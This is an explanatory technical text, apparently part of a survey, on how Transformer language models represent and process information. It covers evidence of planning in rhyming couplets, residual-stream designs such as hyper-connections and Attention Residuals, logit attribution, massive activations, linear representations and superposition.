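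Rhyming couplets can test whether a model plans ahead, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word several words earlier. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had trained a second network to split the model's activity into features, most of which respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

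This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but only in one model and on a small set of examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had no plan in the other half or had one that their method failed to detect.

Results in open models are mixed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completes the same rhyme without any sign of a plan. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found more evidence of planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations for first lines ending in a target sound, subtracted the average for lines ending in another sound, and added the difference at one position at the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, the second line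 then ended in the target sound about as often as the model normally rhymed.

The researchers also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the right sound more often than chance, so the rest of the line had already been leading up to the rhyme. The same was true of lines the model wrote with the edit applied. The researchers concluded that such planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

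Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The largest model planned one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", its active features for "accountant" made it write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the two largest models end the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had. This conflicts with the result from Maar and colleagues, perhaps because the two groups changed different things. Hanna and Ameisen edited individual rhyme features, and their search missed many of these.

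Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether open models use the line break as Claude does. They trained small classifiers to predict the rhyming word from the activations there, which worked better in larger Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time, and replacing the outputs of five attention heads had most of this effect. In every other model, including Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the activation at the line break had almost no effect, although the classifiers could predict the rhyme from it. Replacing the activation at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme.

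Most of these open models, then, seem to keep attending to the word they have to rhyme with. This also makes the edits by Maar and colleagues harder to interpret, since most of their models responded strongly only to edits at that word. An edit there may change the sound that the model looks up later without changing any plan for a particular word. The finding that intermediate words adapt to the rhyme is better evidence of planning.

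Outside poetry, models appear to plan only a short way ahead. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's classifiers could not predict the token eight places ahead any better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that the activations of models writing a chain of thought contained little information about later steps, except on tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and in several of the experiments larger models showed more signs of planning.

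### Alternatives to one token at a time

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, without seeing the ones in between. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried an extreme version on their star graphs, replacing the correct path in the input with meaningless tokens. This removed the shortcut, and on some of the easier graphs the models learned to find the right path, learning the last steps first and working backwards. On most graphs, however, they could not even fit the training data. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, predicting several tokens ahead speeds up generation without changing what the model can compute.

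With vector feedback, the model uses its own final vector as the next input instead of choosing a token. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, with 16-bit numbers, that vector carries 65,536 bits, compared with 17 for a token. Vector feedback also makes training slower, because the computation at each position can't start until the top layer at the previous position has been computed.

A looped model runs the same layers several times before it chooses a token. Running 32 layers four times gives a depth of 128 layers without extra weights.

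Both designs allow longer reasoning that never appears in the text. In models that feed their results back in this way, opaque serial depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the logarithm of the length as in standard models. The widely used open models described so far, from Llama 3.1 to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, still feed back tokens instead.

Diffusion language models start with a block of placeholder or random tokens and revise the whole block over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, so a later word can affect an earlier one. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the corresponding model that writes one token at a time. For texts of 256,000 tokens, the ordinary model's opaque serial depth is at most 21,235 operations. The limit for DiffusionGemma is 608,016, or 28.6 times as much, if people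 can't interpret what passes from one round to the next. If they can, each round counts as a readable step, and the limit drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

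## What does each layer do to the vector it receives?

A Transformer layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The attention block goes first: it computes a vector and adds it to the residual stream. The MLP then reads the updated stream, computes a second vector and adds that too. Zhang and colleagues write this as two steps. With x for the vector at one position, they are

x′ = x + attention(x)

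x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention block also reads the vectors at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out. The new vector x″ is the old one plus the attention output plus the MLP output. The next layer starts from x″ and does the same, so for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B we can write the last vector as one long sum:

final vector = embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + … + attention₃₂ + MLP₃₂

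This sum has 65 terms. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention block's output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, which is hard to see in most descriptions of the Transformer because they join the heads into one large matrix multiplication. Listing the heads separately gives 1,057 terms. Each MLP output is also a sum, with one term per neuron, and listing the neurons separately as well gives 459,777 terms.

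### From image recognition to language models

The idea of adding to a vector instead of replacing it comes from earlier neural networks. In 2015, networks with more layers were harder to train. To address this, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had each group of layers learn only the difference between its input and the desired output, and added this difference (the residual) back to the input. When the desired output is close to the input, the group only has to output numbers near zero. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they tested networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as deep as the earlier VGG networks. A combination of these networks won that year's ImageNet classification contest with an error rate of 3.57%.

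Addition makes training easier because it helps the training signal reach the early layers. To adjust an early layer, the training program calculates how much a small change there would affect the loss. It does this by multiplying together the sensitivities of all the later layers. Suppose each of three layers computes an output that changes by a tenth as much as its input. If each output replaces the input, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If each output is added to the input, every factor is 1 + 0.1, and the product is 1.331. *Attention Residuals* (2026) shows that for vectors, however many layers there are, expanding the product always gives one term that carries the signal back unchanged.

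Elhage and colleagues trace the design back further, to highway networks and LSTMs. They used the same sum to explain how a trained model works. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each block reads from it with a matrix multiplication and writes to it by addition. Whatever layer 3 adds is therefore still part of the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between adds its negative. The researchers saw hints that some components do this, such as neurons that write nearly the opposite of the direction they read.

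In a typical model, each MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. Their contributions have to overlap. Researchers can't recover these contributions from the final vector alone, because many different sets of vectors have the same sum. To know what each component added, they have to record its output during the forward pass.

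### Splitting a logit among its sources

For example, a model might have a width of 2, one layer, and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The embedding is (1, 0), the attention block adds (0, 2), and the MLP adds (1, −1), so the final vector is (2, 1). The unembedding column for A is (1, 0) and the one for B is (0, 1), so A's logit is 2 and B's is 1.

The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so we can take each source's dot product with the two columns separately.

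| Source | Vector | Contribution to A's logit | Contribution to B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Attention | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| MLP | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this method direct logit attribution. Probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so breaking down A's logit minus B's is more informative. The embedding contributes 1 to this difference, the attention block −2 and the MLP 2, for a total of 1. The softmax turns that into a 73% probability for A.

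The split includes only each component's direct contribution, which is what the component itself adds to the final sum. What a later component adds can also depend on what earlier ones added. Suppose the MLP in the example has a single neuron, whose activation equals the second number in the vector it receives (or zero if that number is negative). The neuron adds (0.5, −0.5) times its activation to the vector. After the attention block, the vector is (1, 2), so the activation is 2 and the neuron adds (1, −1), as in the table.

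Setting the attention output to zero leaves A's lead over B at 1, even though the table lists attention's contribution as −2, which suggests the lead would grow to 3. Without attention, the neuron receives (1, 0), so its activation is zero, it adds nothing, and the final vector is (1, 0). Attention had lowered A's lead by 2 directly and raised it by 2 through the MLP, so the two effects canceled. In a model with 32 layers, a component can act through thousands of such indirect routes. Direct logit attribution is therefore a quick way to find components worth testing, and an ablation shows what the model does without them.

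### Normalisation

The update equation above leaves out a step. Before a block reads the residual stream, the model rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size:

x′ = x + attention(norm(x))

Llama and most other recent models use RMSNorm. It divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry), then multiplies each entry by a number learned in training. The stream itself keeps its original size. The model normalises the vector once more just before the unembedding.

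For the vector (2, 1), the root mean square is √((4 + 1)/2), or 1.58. If the learned multipliers are all 1, the normalised vector is (1.26, 0.63), and these are the new logits. We can divide every contribution in the table by 1.58, and the columns still add up to the logits. But the 1.58 depends on all the contributions. The embedding adds nothing to B's logit, yet if we remove it and keep the other two outputs, the sum becomes (1, 1), its root mean square is 1, and B's logit rises from 0.63 to 1.

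Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside in their analysis because everything except its changing scale factor can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. A researcher splitting a real model's logits into contributions from each component can keep the scale factor from the original run. The contributions then add up exactly, but the split leaves out any effect a component has by changing the length of the whole vector.

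### The vector grows with depth

Since every block adds to the stream and nothing scales it back down, the vector tends to get longer from layer to layer. Each block's share of the total therefore shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. For example, adding (0, 1) to (2, 0) turns the vector by about 27 degrees, but adding it to (10, 0) turns the vector by less than 6 degrees, which leaves the next block's normalised input almost unchanged. An edit of fixed size likewise has less effect on a longer vector.

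*Attention Residuals* reports that the size of the accumulated sum grows in proportion to the number of layers. In the ordinary model trained for comparison, later layers learned to produce larger and larger outputs to keep their influence. The paper also cites a finding that many layers of a trained model can be removed with little loss, which would make sense if their contributions are small compared with the sum.

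### Do the individual coordinates mean anything?

In principle, a single coordinate of the residual stream has no meaning on its own. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that we could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's output. In the example, a quarter turn anticlockwise takes the final vector (2, 1) to (−1, 2), A's column to (0, 1) and B's column to (−1, 0). The logits are still 2 and 1, even though the first coordinate has changed from 2 to −1. This also works with RMSNorm, because a rotation keeps the vector's length and the learned multipliers can be merged into the next matrix before the rotation. The neurons inside an MLP are different, because the model applies a non-linear function to each of them separately.

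Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values in the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur at just two of the 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. As *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) restates their criterion, a massive activation is a value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median. The coordinates differ between models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists 138, 378 and 447 for GPT-2 and 788, 1384 and 4062 for a Llama model.

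These values hardly change with the text, and Sun and colleagues found that the model depends on them. They work like a bias, a constant that a network adds whatever its input. They also draw attention towards the tokens that carry them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the massive activation in Qwen3-4B appears at one layer, after which the vector at that token keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, on every input tested. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations did not form when researchers gave models explicit bias terms inside the attention block.

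It is less clear why they lie along single coordinates, when any direction would work. The cause may be Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the adjustment to each weight separately. Its steps therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, even though the network's output does not.

Massive activations can distort simple measurements. Two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers, with typical entries of about 0.1, have a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) of about 0. Setting the same coordinate to 300 in both raises it to 0.9995, although the other 4,095 numbers are still unrelated. Similarly, the first token can account for most of the average vector length over a text. Researchers who compare activations therefore often leave out the first token.

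### Several streams instead of one

Everything so far assumes one vector per position and plain addition. Some of the largest open models of 2026 no longer work this way.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, a paper from ByteDance, replaced the single stream with several parallel ones. They wanted to escape a trade-off in earlier designs, in which either the training signal fades on its way back through the layers or the vectors in neighbouring layers become too alike. With n streams of width d, the state at one position is a table X with n rows and d columns, and each block updates it by

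X_new = M X + W F(R X)

where F is the attention block or MLP, including its normalisation. R contains n reading weights, which combine the streams into one vector of ordinary width for the block. W contains n writing weights, which determine how much of the block's output goes to each stream. M is an n-by-n matrix that mixes the streams with one another. The model computes part of each weight from the current state, so the weights differ from token to token. With a single stream and all weights equal to 1, the equation is the ordinary update.

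Since F still works on one vector of ordinary width, the extra streams add little arithmetic. But the mixing matrices can make the streams grow rapidly, because their effects multiply across blocks. If each of 64 blocks enlarges the streams by 10%, the last state is about 450 times too large. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek measured this effect in a model with 27 billion weights. The combined mixing could amplify a signal by a factor of nearly 3,000, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

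Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, forces M to be doubly stochastic: no entry is negative, and every row and every column adds up to 1. For example, with two streams containing (2, 1) and (0, 3), the matrix

| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To stream 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| To stream 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

produces (1.8, 1.2) and (0.2, 2.8). The average of the two streams is (1, 2) both before and after. Multiplying doubly stochastic matrices gives another doubly stochastic matrix, so the average survives any number of layers. To obtain such a matrix, the model makes all entries positive with an exponential, then rescales the columns and the rows in turn, 20 times over. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, but the largest amplification fell to about 1.6.

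The 27-billion-weight model with mHC ended training with a loss 0.021 lower than that of the same model with an ordinary residual stream. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it scored 51.0, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary model and 48.9 for unconstrained hyper-connections. Training with four streams took 6.7% longer.

*DeepSeek-V4* uses mHC in both of its models. According to Raschka, each has four streams, which start as four copies of the token's embedding. After the last layer, separate learned weights merge them into one vector for the unembedding. Each cell in V4-Pro's grid of activations therefore contains four vectors of 7,168 numbers, or 28,672 numbers. V4.1-Flash also has four streams, but each block computes the reading weights for the next block, so the chip has to go through the state only once per block.

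A logit in such a model still splits into contributions, but they are harder to track. What a block writes at layer 5 passes through every later mixing matrix and then the final merge. The weights in these steps depend on the text, so a researcher has to record them along with the block outputs. Because the columns of M each add up to 1, mixing leaves the sum of the four streams unchanged. That sum behaves much like an ordinary residual stream, to which each block adds a multiple of its output. But each block reads its own weighted combination of the streams, which need not be the sum and can depend on differences between streams that don't show up in the sum.

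### What the parallel streams contain

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the streams contain different information. They trained and released an mHC model with 781 million weights and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. In the middle layers, the streams fell into two groups with similar activations.

Similar activations may serve different functions, so the researchers also set two streams to zero at one layer and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They then restored one of the two streams and measured how much of this change disappeared, averaging the result over layers.

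| Streams removed | Stream restored | Share of the change undone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 80.6% |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 74.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 66.6% |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 82.4% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely interchangeable, while stream 3 makes up for the loss of stream 1 better than stream 1 makes up for the loss of stream 3. But restoring stream 3 leaves only stream 1 missing, so a high score may just mean that the model barely needs stream 1. Whichever stream was removed along with stream 1, restoring it undid more than 80% of the change, which is consistent with this explanation. The model is also weak, passing the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

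In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found an even more uneven division of labour in small models with a simplified version of mHC. One of the four streams supplied most of what the blocks read, received most of what they wrote, and grew much longer than the others. From layer 4 onwards, it also contained most of the interpretable features that a second network extracted from the activations. After the first few layers, the mixing matrices barely mixed the streams. The researchers then trained models in which five of every six mixing matrices did no mixing, and these predicted the training dataset's validation text about as well as the earlier models.

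This seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues, who found that mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from hyper-connections. But Xie and colleagues compared against a model with no mixing, while Alimaskina and colleagues left some in place, which may be enough. The streams also start identical, so a small early advantage for one can keep growing. When Alimaskina and colleagues initially scaled each copy of the embedding slightly differently, one stream dominated less and the models predicted text better. Neither group tested a model anywhere near the size of DeepSeek-V4, so that model may use its four streams differently.

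Most tools for reading activations are built for a single stream, as Peng and colleagues note. A classifier for DeepSeek-V4's activations can use one stream, all four joined, or the combined vector that a particular block reads. One stream may miss information that is in the others. The combined vector has the usual width, but the next block combines the streams with different weights, so a direction found at one block may not work at the next. If two streams contain much the same information, editing only one leaves the original in the other, where later blocks can still read it.

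### Choosing among earlier outputs

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, changed the residual stream in another way. In an ordinary model, a block receives the plain sum of everything before it. With Attention Residuals, each block receives a weighted average instead:

input to block l = α₀ × embedding + α₁ × output₁ + … + αₗ₋₁ × outputₗ₋₁

Each block has its own set of weights, which are positive and add up to 1. To compute them, the model normalises each earlier output, takes its dot product with that block's learned vector, and applies a softmax to the results. The weights vary with the text because the earlier outputs do, even though the learned vector is the same for every text.

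The three vectors in the small example are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, −1). A block that weights them by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 receives the weighted sum (0.75, 0.25), which points mostly towards token A. A block with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 receives (0.2, 1.5), which points mostly towards B. In an ordinary stream, both blocks would receive the unweighted sum, (2, 1).

Storing every output for every token takes a lot of memory, so large models use a version that stores less. It adds up the outputs within each group of neighbouring blocks as usual, then takes the weighted average over the groups. Moonshot tested this in a model with 48 billion weights and 27 layers, in which each block averaged over at most nine groups and the embedding. The vector's growth restarted in each group instead of continuing to the last layer. The model matched or beat an ordinary one on all 15 benchmarks. The largest gain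 was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 44.4 against 36.9. In smaller models, the method reduced the loss by as much as about 25% more training compute would.

The learned weights still resemble an ordinary residual stream in some ways. In a 16-layer test model, each block gave the most weight to the output just before it, and the embedding kept some weight at every layer. Attention blocks drew on a wider range of earlier outputs than MLPs did.

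Kimi (2026) announced that Kimi K3, its model with 2.8 trillion weights, uses Attention Residuals. Moonshot released the weights in July. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a smaller model that uses the same design with layers in groups of four. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, giving each block several weighted averages computed from different versions of the earlier outputs. They estimate that this reaches a given loss with 1.58 times less compute than an ordinary stream, compared with 1.35 times for Attention Residuals and 1.30 times for mHC.

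Outlier coordinates remain a problem in this design. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) found that its extreme values are larger than those in a standard Transformer.

Attention Residuals also change what an edit does. In an ordinary model, a vector added to the stream at layer 10 becomes part of the sum that every later layer reads. In the full version of Attention Residuals, a vector added to one block's input affects only that block's output, because the next block computes its own input from the stored outputs. To reach all later blocks, a researcher has to change one of the stored outputs, and each later block then applies its own weight to the change.

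## How does a vector hold information?

A coordinate of the residual stream usually means nothing on its own, so researchers look for information in directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each property of a text, such as its language, along one direction in activation space.

The idea is older than Transformers. In 2013, researchers found that taking the embedding of "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the embedding of "queen". Such arithmetic doesn't always work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of embeddings solved 75% of the word analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one.

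### Three separate claims

The hypothesis combines three claims about an activation h:

- We can read a property off h by taking its dot product with a fixed vector.
- We can change the property, and leave others alone, by adding a fixed vector to h.
- The whole of h is a sum of such vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its property: h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

Being able to read a property doesn't mean we can change it. Suppose a model writes a property into both entries of a two-number vector, but later layers use only the second entry. We can read the property perfectly by taking the dot product with (1, 0), but adding (1, 0) to the vector has no effect on the output. Even if we can read and change a hundred properties, the rest of the vector may have some other form. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as the claim about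 the whole sum, which is the hardest of the three to test.

### A formal version

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives precise definitions of reading and changing a concept in the last layer. The paper defines a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same. For example, "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, and so do "man" and "woman".

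Let λ be the final vector for a text, and γ(y) the unembedding column for token y. The concept has a linear representation if γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and all similar differences point in one direction, γ̄. Since logits are dot products, it follows that

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α (λ · γ̄),

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So we can read the concept with the same vector γ̄ for every pair of words.

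The vector λ̄ changes the concept. It points from texts such as "He is the monarch of England," to texts such as "She is the monarch of England,". Adding a multiple of λ̄ to λ raises the odds of "queen" over "king". It leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged, because whether a word is French or English can vary independently of whether it is male or female.

The vectors γ̄ and λ̄ can point in different directions because training doesn't determine the angles between concepts. If we double the first entry of every unembedding column and halve the first entry of every final vector, the logits stay the same. But the doubling turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which aren't perpendicular. Park and colleagues therefore use a modified dot product, called the causal inner product, under which independent concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it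 from how the unembedding columns vary across the vocabulary and can use it to calculate λ̄ from γ̄.

They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up much better than differences between random words. When they added the male–female vector after "Long live the", "queen" became the most probable next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. Most of the concepts were also nearly perpendicular to one another, but this is weaker evidence because, as Lee and colleagues note, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

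This version applies only to concepts with two opposite values. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends it to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

### Why directions should form

Every attention head and neuron starts by taking dot products between its weights and the vector it receives. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a neuron can therefore detect a property in one step if that property lies along a direction.

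Other ways of storing a property take more work to read. Suppose a property is present when a vector is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and absent when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). For any direction, the two dot products for "present" average zero, and so do the two for "absent", so no cut-off can separate "present" from "absent". The model would need one layer to compute the property and another to use it.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that next-token training also favours representing concepts as directions. In the paper's simplified model of language, each text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to a royal person, but not whether that person is male or female.

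Suppose the odds of female over male don't depend on the other concepts. A well-trained model then has the same log odds for "queen" over "king" as for "woman" over "man", so λ has the same dot product with the "queen" unembedding column minus the "king" column as with the "woman" column minus the "man" column. If this holds for a wide enough range of texts, the two differences must be equal.

Real text rarely meets this condition, so Jiang and colleagues also studied gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights during training. After a text that requires a female word, every male word should have a probability near zero. This requires a large gap between the logits of female and male words, so the differences between their columns keep growing during training. Each training step adds multiples of the same text vectors to all of these differences. Jiang and colleagues proved that,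 in a simplified version of the task, the differences all end up pointing the same way.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for one concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. The predicted alignment also appeared in LLaMA-2, but it was weaker. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem: under certain conditions, if several models give the same probabilities to every text, a linear property holds in all of them or in none.

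These theorems cover only the last layer, but Lee and colleagues report that experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Nobody has explained why. One possible reason is that many components still have to read a vector in the middle of the network, while only the unembedding reads the final vector. The training data may also matter. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in text, but not between companies and their chief executives.

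### The Othello experiments

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs, and a disc changes colour when the opponent encloses it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small Transformer trained to continue lists of moves with legal moves. The network has eight layers and a width of 512. Its training data included no boards or rules.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear classifiers were correct up to 98.7% of the time, but linear ones reached only about 75%. Always guessing the most likely colour gave 62%. The network therefore seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

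In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear classifiers to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of its colour, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. On Black's turn, a disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move; on White's turn, it is black if it belongs to the opponent. This has the same form as the example with (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a linear classifier can't read colour from ownership and turn. The network represented ownership, which is more useful for finding legal moves because the same rules then apply on every turn.

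Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used these directions by adding them to the residual stream to change the owner of one disc. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear classifier can read the board even in a network with a single layer.

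So we can use simple vectors to read and change this network's representation of the board. The experiments don't show that the whole activation is a sum of such vectors, and the board doesn't account for everything the network does. Late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has a simpler method for these positions, perhaps because most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves.

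The experiments also show that a linear classifier may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong property, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that the neuron represents distance non-linearly or that it represents squared distance linearly.

### More features than dimensions

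A feature is a property that a model represents. In superposition, a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by using directions that overlap. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a vector of 4,096 numbers could hold only 4,096 features.

For example, a plane can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions have a cosine of −0.5, so when one feature is present, the dot products with the other two directions are −0.5 instead of zero. This is called interference. A neuron can remove it by setting negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU.

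| Features present | Activation | The three dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature can be read at full strength when it is the only one present. When two are present, each is read at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Whether this arrangement works therefore depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, then when any feature is present, it is the only one 95% of the time. If each is present half the time, this falls to 43%. Features that are rarely present are called sparse, and many properties of text are sparse. For example, most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

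Wide vectors have room for many more features. The cosine of two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the width, so at width 4,096 it is about 0.016. If 100 other features are present at strength 1, their interference has random signs, so it adds up to about 0.016 × √100 = 0.16, which is small compared with the 1 that a present feature contributes. If 4,096 other features are present, the interference is about 1 and hides the feature.

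Among 50,000 random directions at this width, there is usually no pair with a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if the model has to read each feature linearly.

### Superposition in toy models

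To see whether training produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built very small networks that compress n features into m numbers and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, and each column of W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each of these directions, and b adds a constant to each result. Every feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weights some features more than others.

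With five features and two numbers, the result depended on sparsity:

- When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs.
- When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Neighbouring vectors in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so they cause positive interference that ReLU alone doesn't remove. The network learned a negative bias b, which pushes small positive values below zero, and lengthened its vectors to compensate. Without ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because the interference always added more error than storing an extra feature removed.

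Larger toy models, which represented 400 features with 30 numbers, often arranged the features' directions in regular shapes. A feature's share of a dimension is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines between its direction and every feature's direction, including its own. In a triangle this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. The shares clustered at values such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where possible, while features that never occurred together got opposite ones.

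These networks show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but the researchers chose the features. In a language model, nobody knows the full list of features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that even when all features are equally important, the same toy model can still leave some out while others overlap.

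Superposition also makes activations harder to interpret. A neuron may respond to several unrelated features, and researchers may need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

### Circles and curves

Some properties need more than a single line to represent. The days of the week repeat, for example, and Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent them in a circle. According to Lee and colleagues, these models represent the months in a circle too.

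If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart. The step from Monday to Tuesday is then 154 degrees from the step from Thursday to Friday, which is almost the opposite direction, so adding one fixed vector can't move every day forward by one. We can still read the day linearly, because the dot product with the direction for Wednesday is highest on Wednesday.

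Numbers can lie on curves too. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) cites a counting-task study by Gurnee and colleagues as evidence that features can have more complex shapes than single directions. A curve is useful if a model has to recognise one particular count, such as 50, because the dot product with a suitable vector can peak there. Along a straight line, the dot product would keep rising or falling past 50.

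Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-token probabilities closely matched the curve. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations lay along a bent line. Linear classifiers told the means apart with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of means further along the line.

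The bend also affected editing. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions at the halfway point were spread too widely. An edit that followed the bend avoided most of this problem. The researchers also varied the spread of the numbers. Adding the line for the mean to the line for the spread did not reconstruct the activations for every combination of mean and spread, so in this case the whole activation is not a sum of separate features.

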